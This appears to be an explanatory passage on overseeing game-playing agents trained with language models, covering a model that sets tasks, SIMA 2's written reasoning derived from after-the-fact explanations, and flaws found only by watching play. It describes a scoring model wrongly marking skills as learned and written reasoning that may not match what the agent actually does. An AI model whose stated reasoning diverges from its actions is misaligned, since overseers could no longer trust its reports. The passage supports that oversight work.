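When a model sets the tasks, the individual instructions are again easy to read, but it matters more which skills the agent practises over thousands of attempts and which never come up. SIMA Team can change the mixture of tasks by changing the task setter's prompt, so the prompt deserves as much attention as a reward function. A task setter that concentrates on weak skills uses the scores to identify them, so if the scoring model wrongly marks a skill as learned, the agent may stop practising it.

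The SIMA 2 agent can write down its reasoning before it acts. It learned to do this from recordings of human play, to which Gemini Pro later added reasoning that fitted the actions. Although the agent's written reasoning influences what it does next, the style of that reasoning comes from explanations written after the fact. It offers useful clues to the agent's decisions, but people still need to compare it with what happens on the screen.

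Whatever role the language model plays, researchers can watch the agent, and this can reveal problems that don't appear in any of the other material. For example, the hallucinated Oracle was discovered in the agents' play, with no sign of it in Llama 2's preferences.
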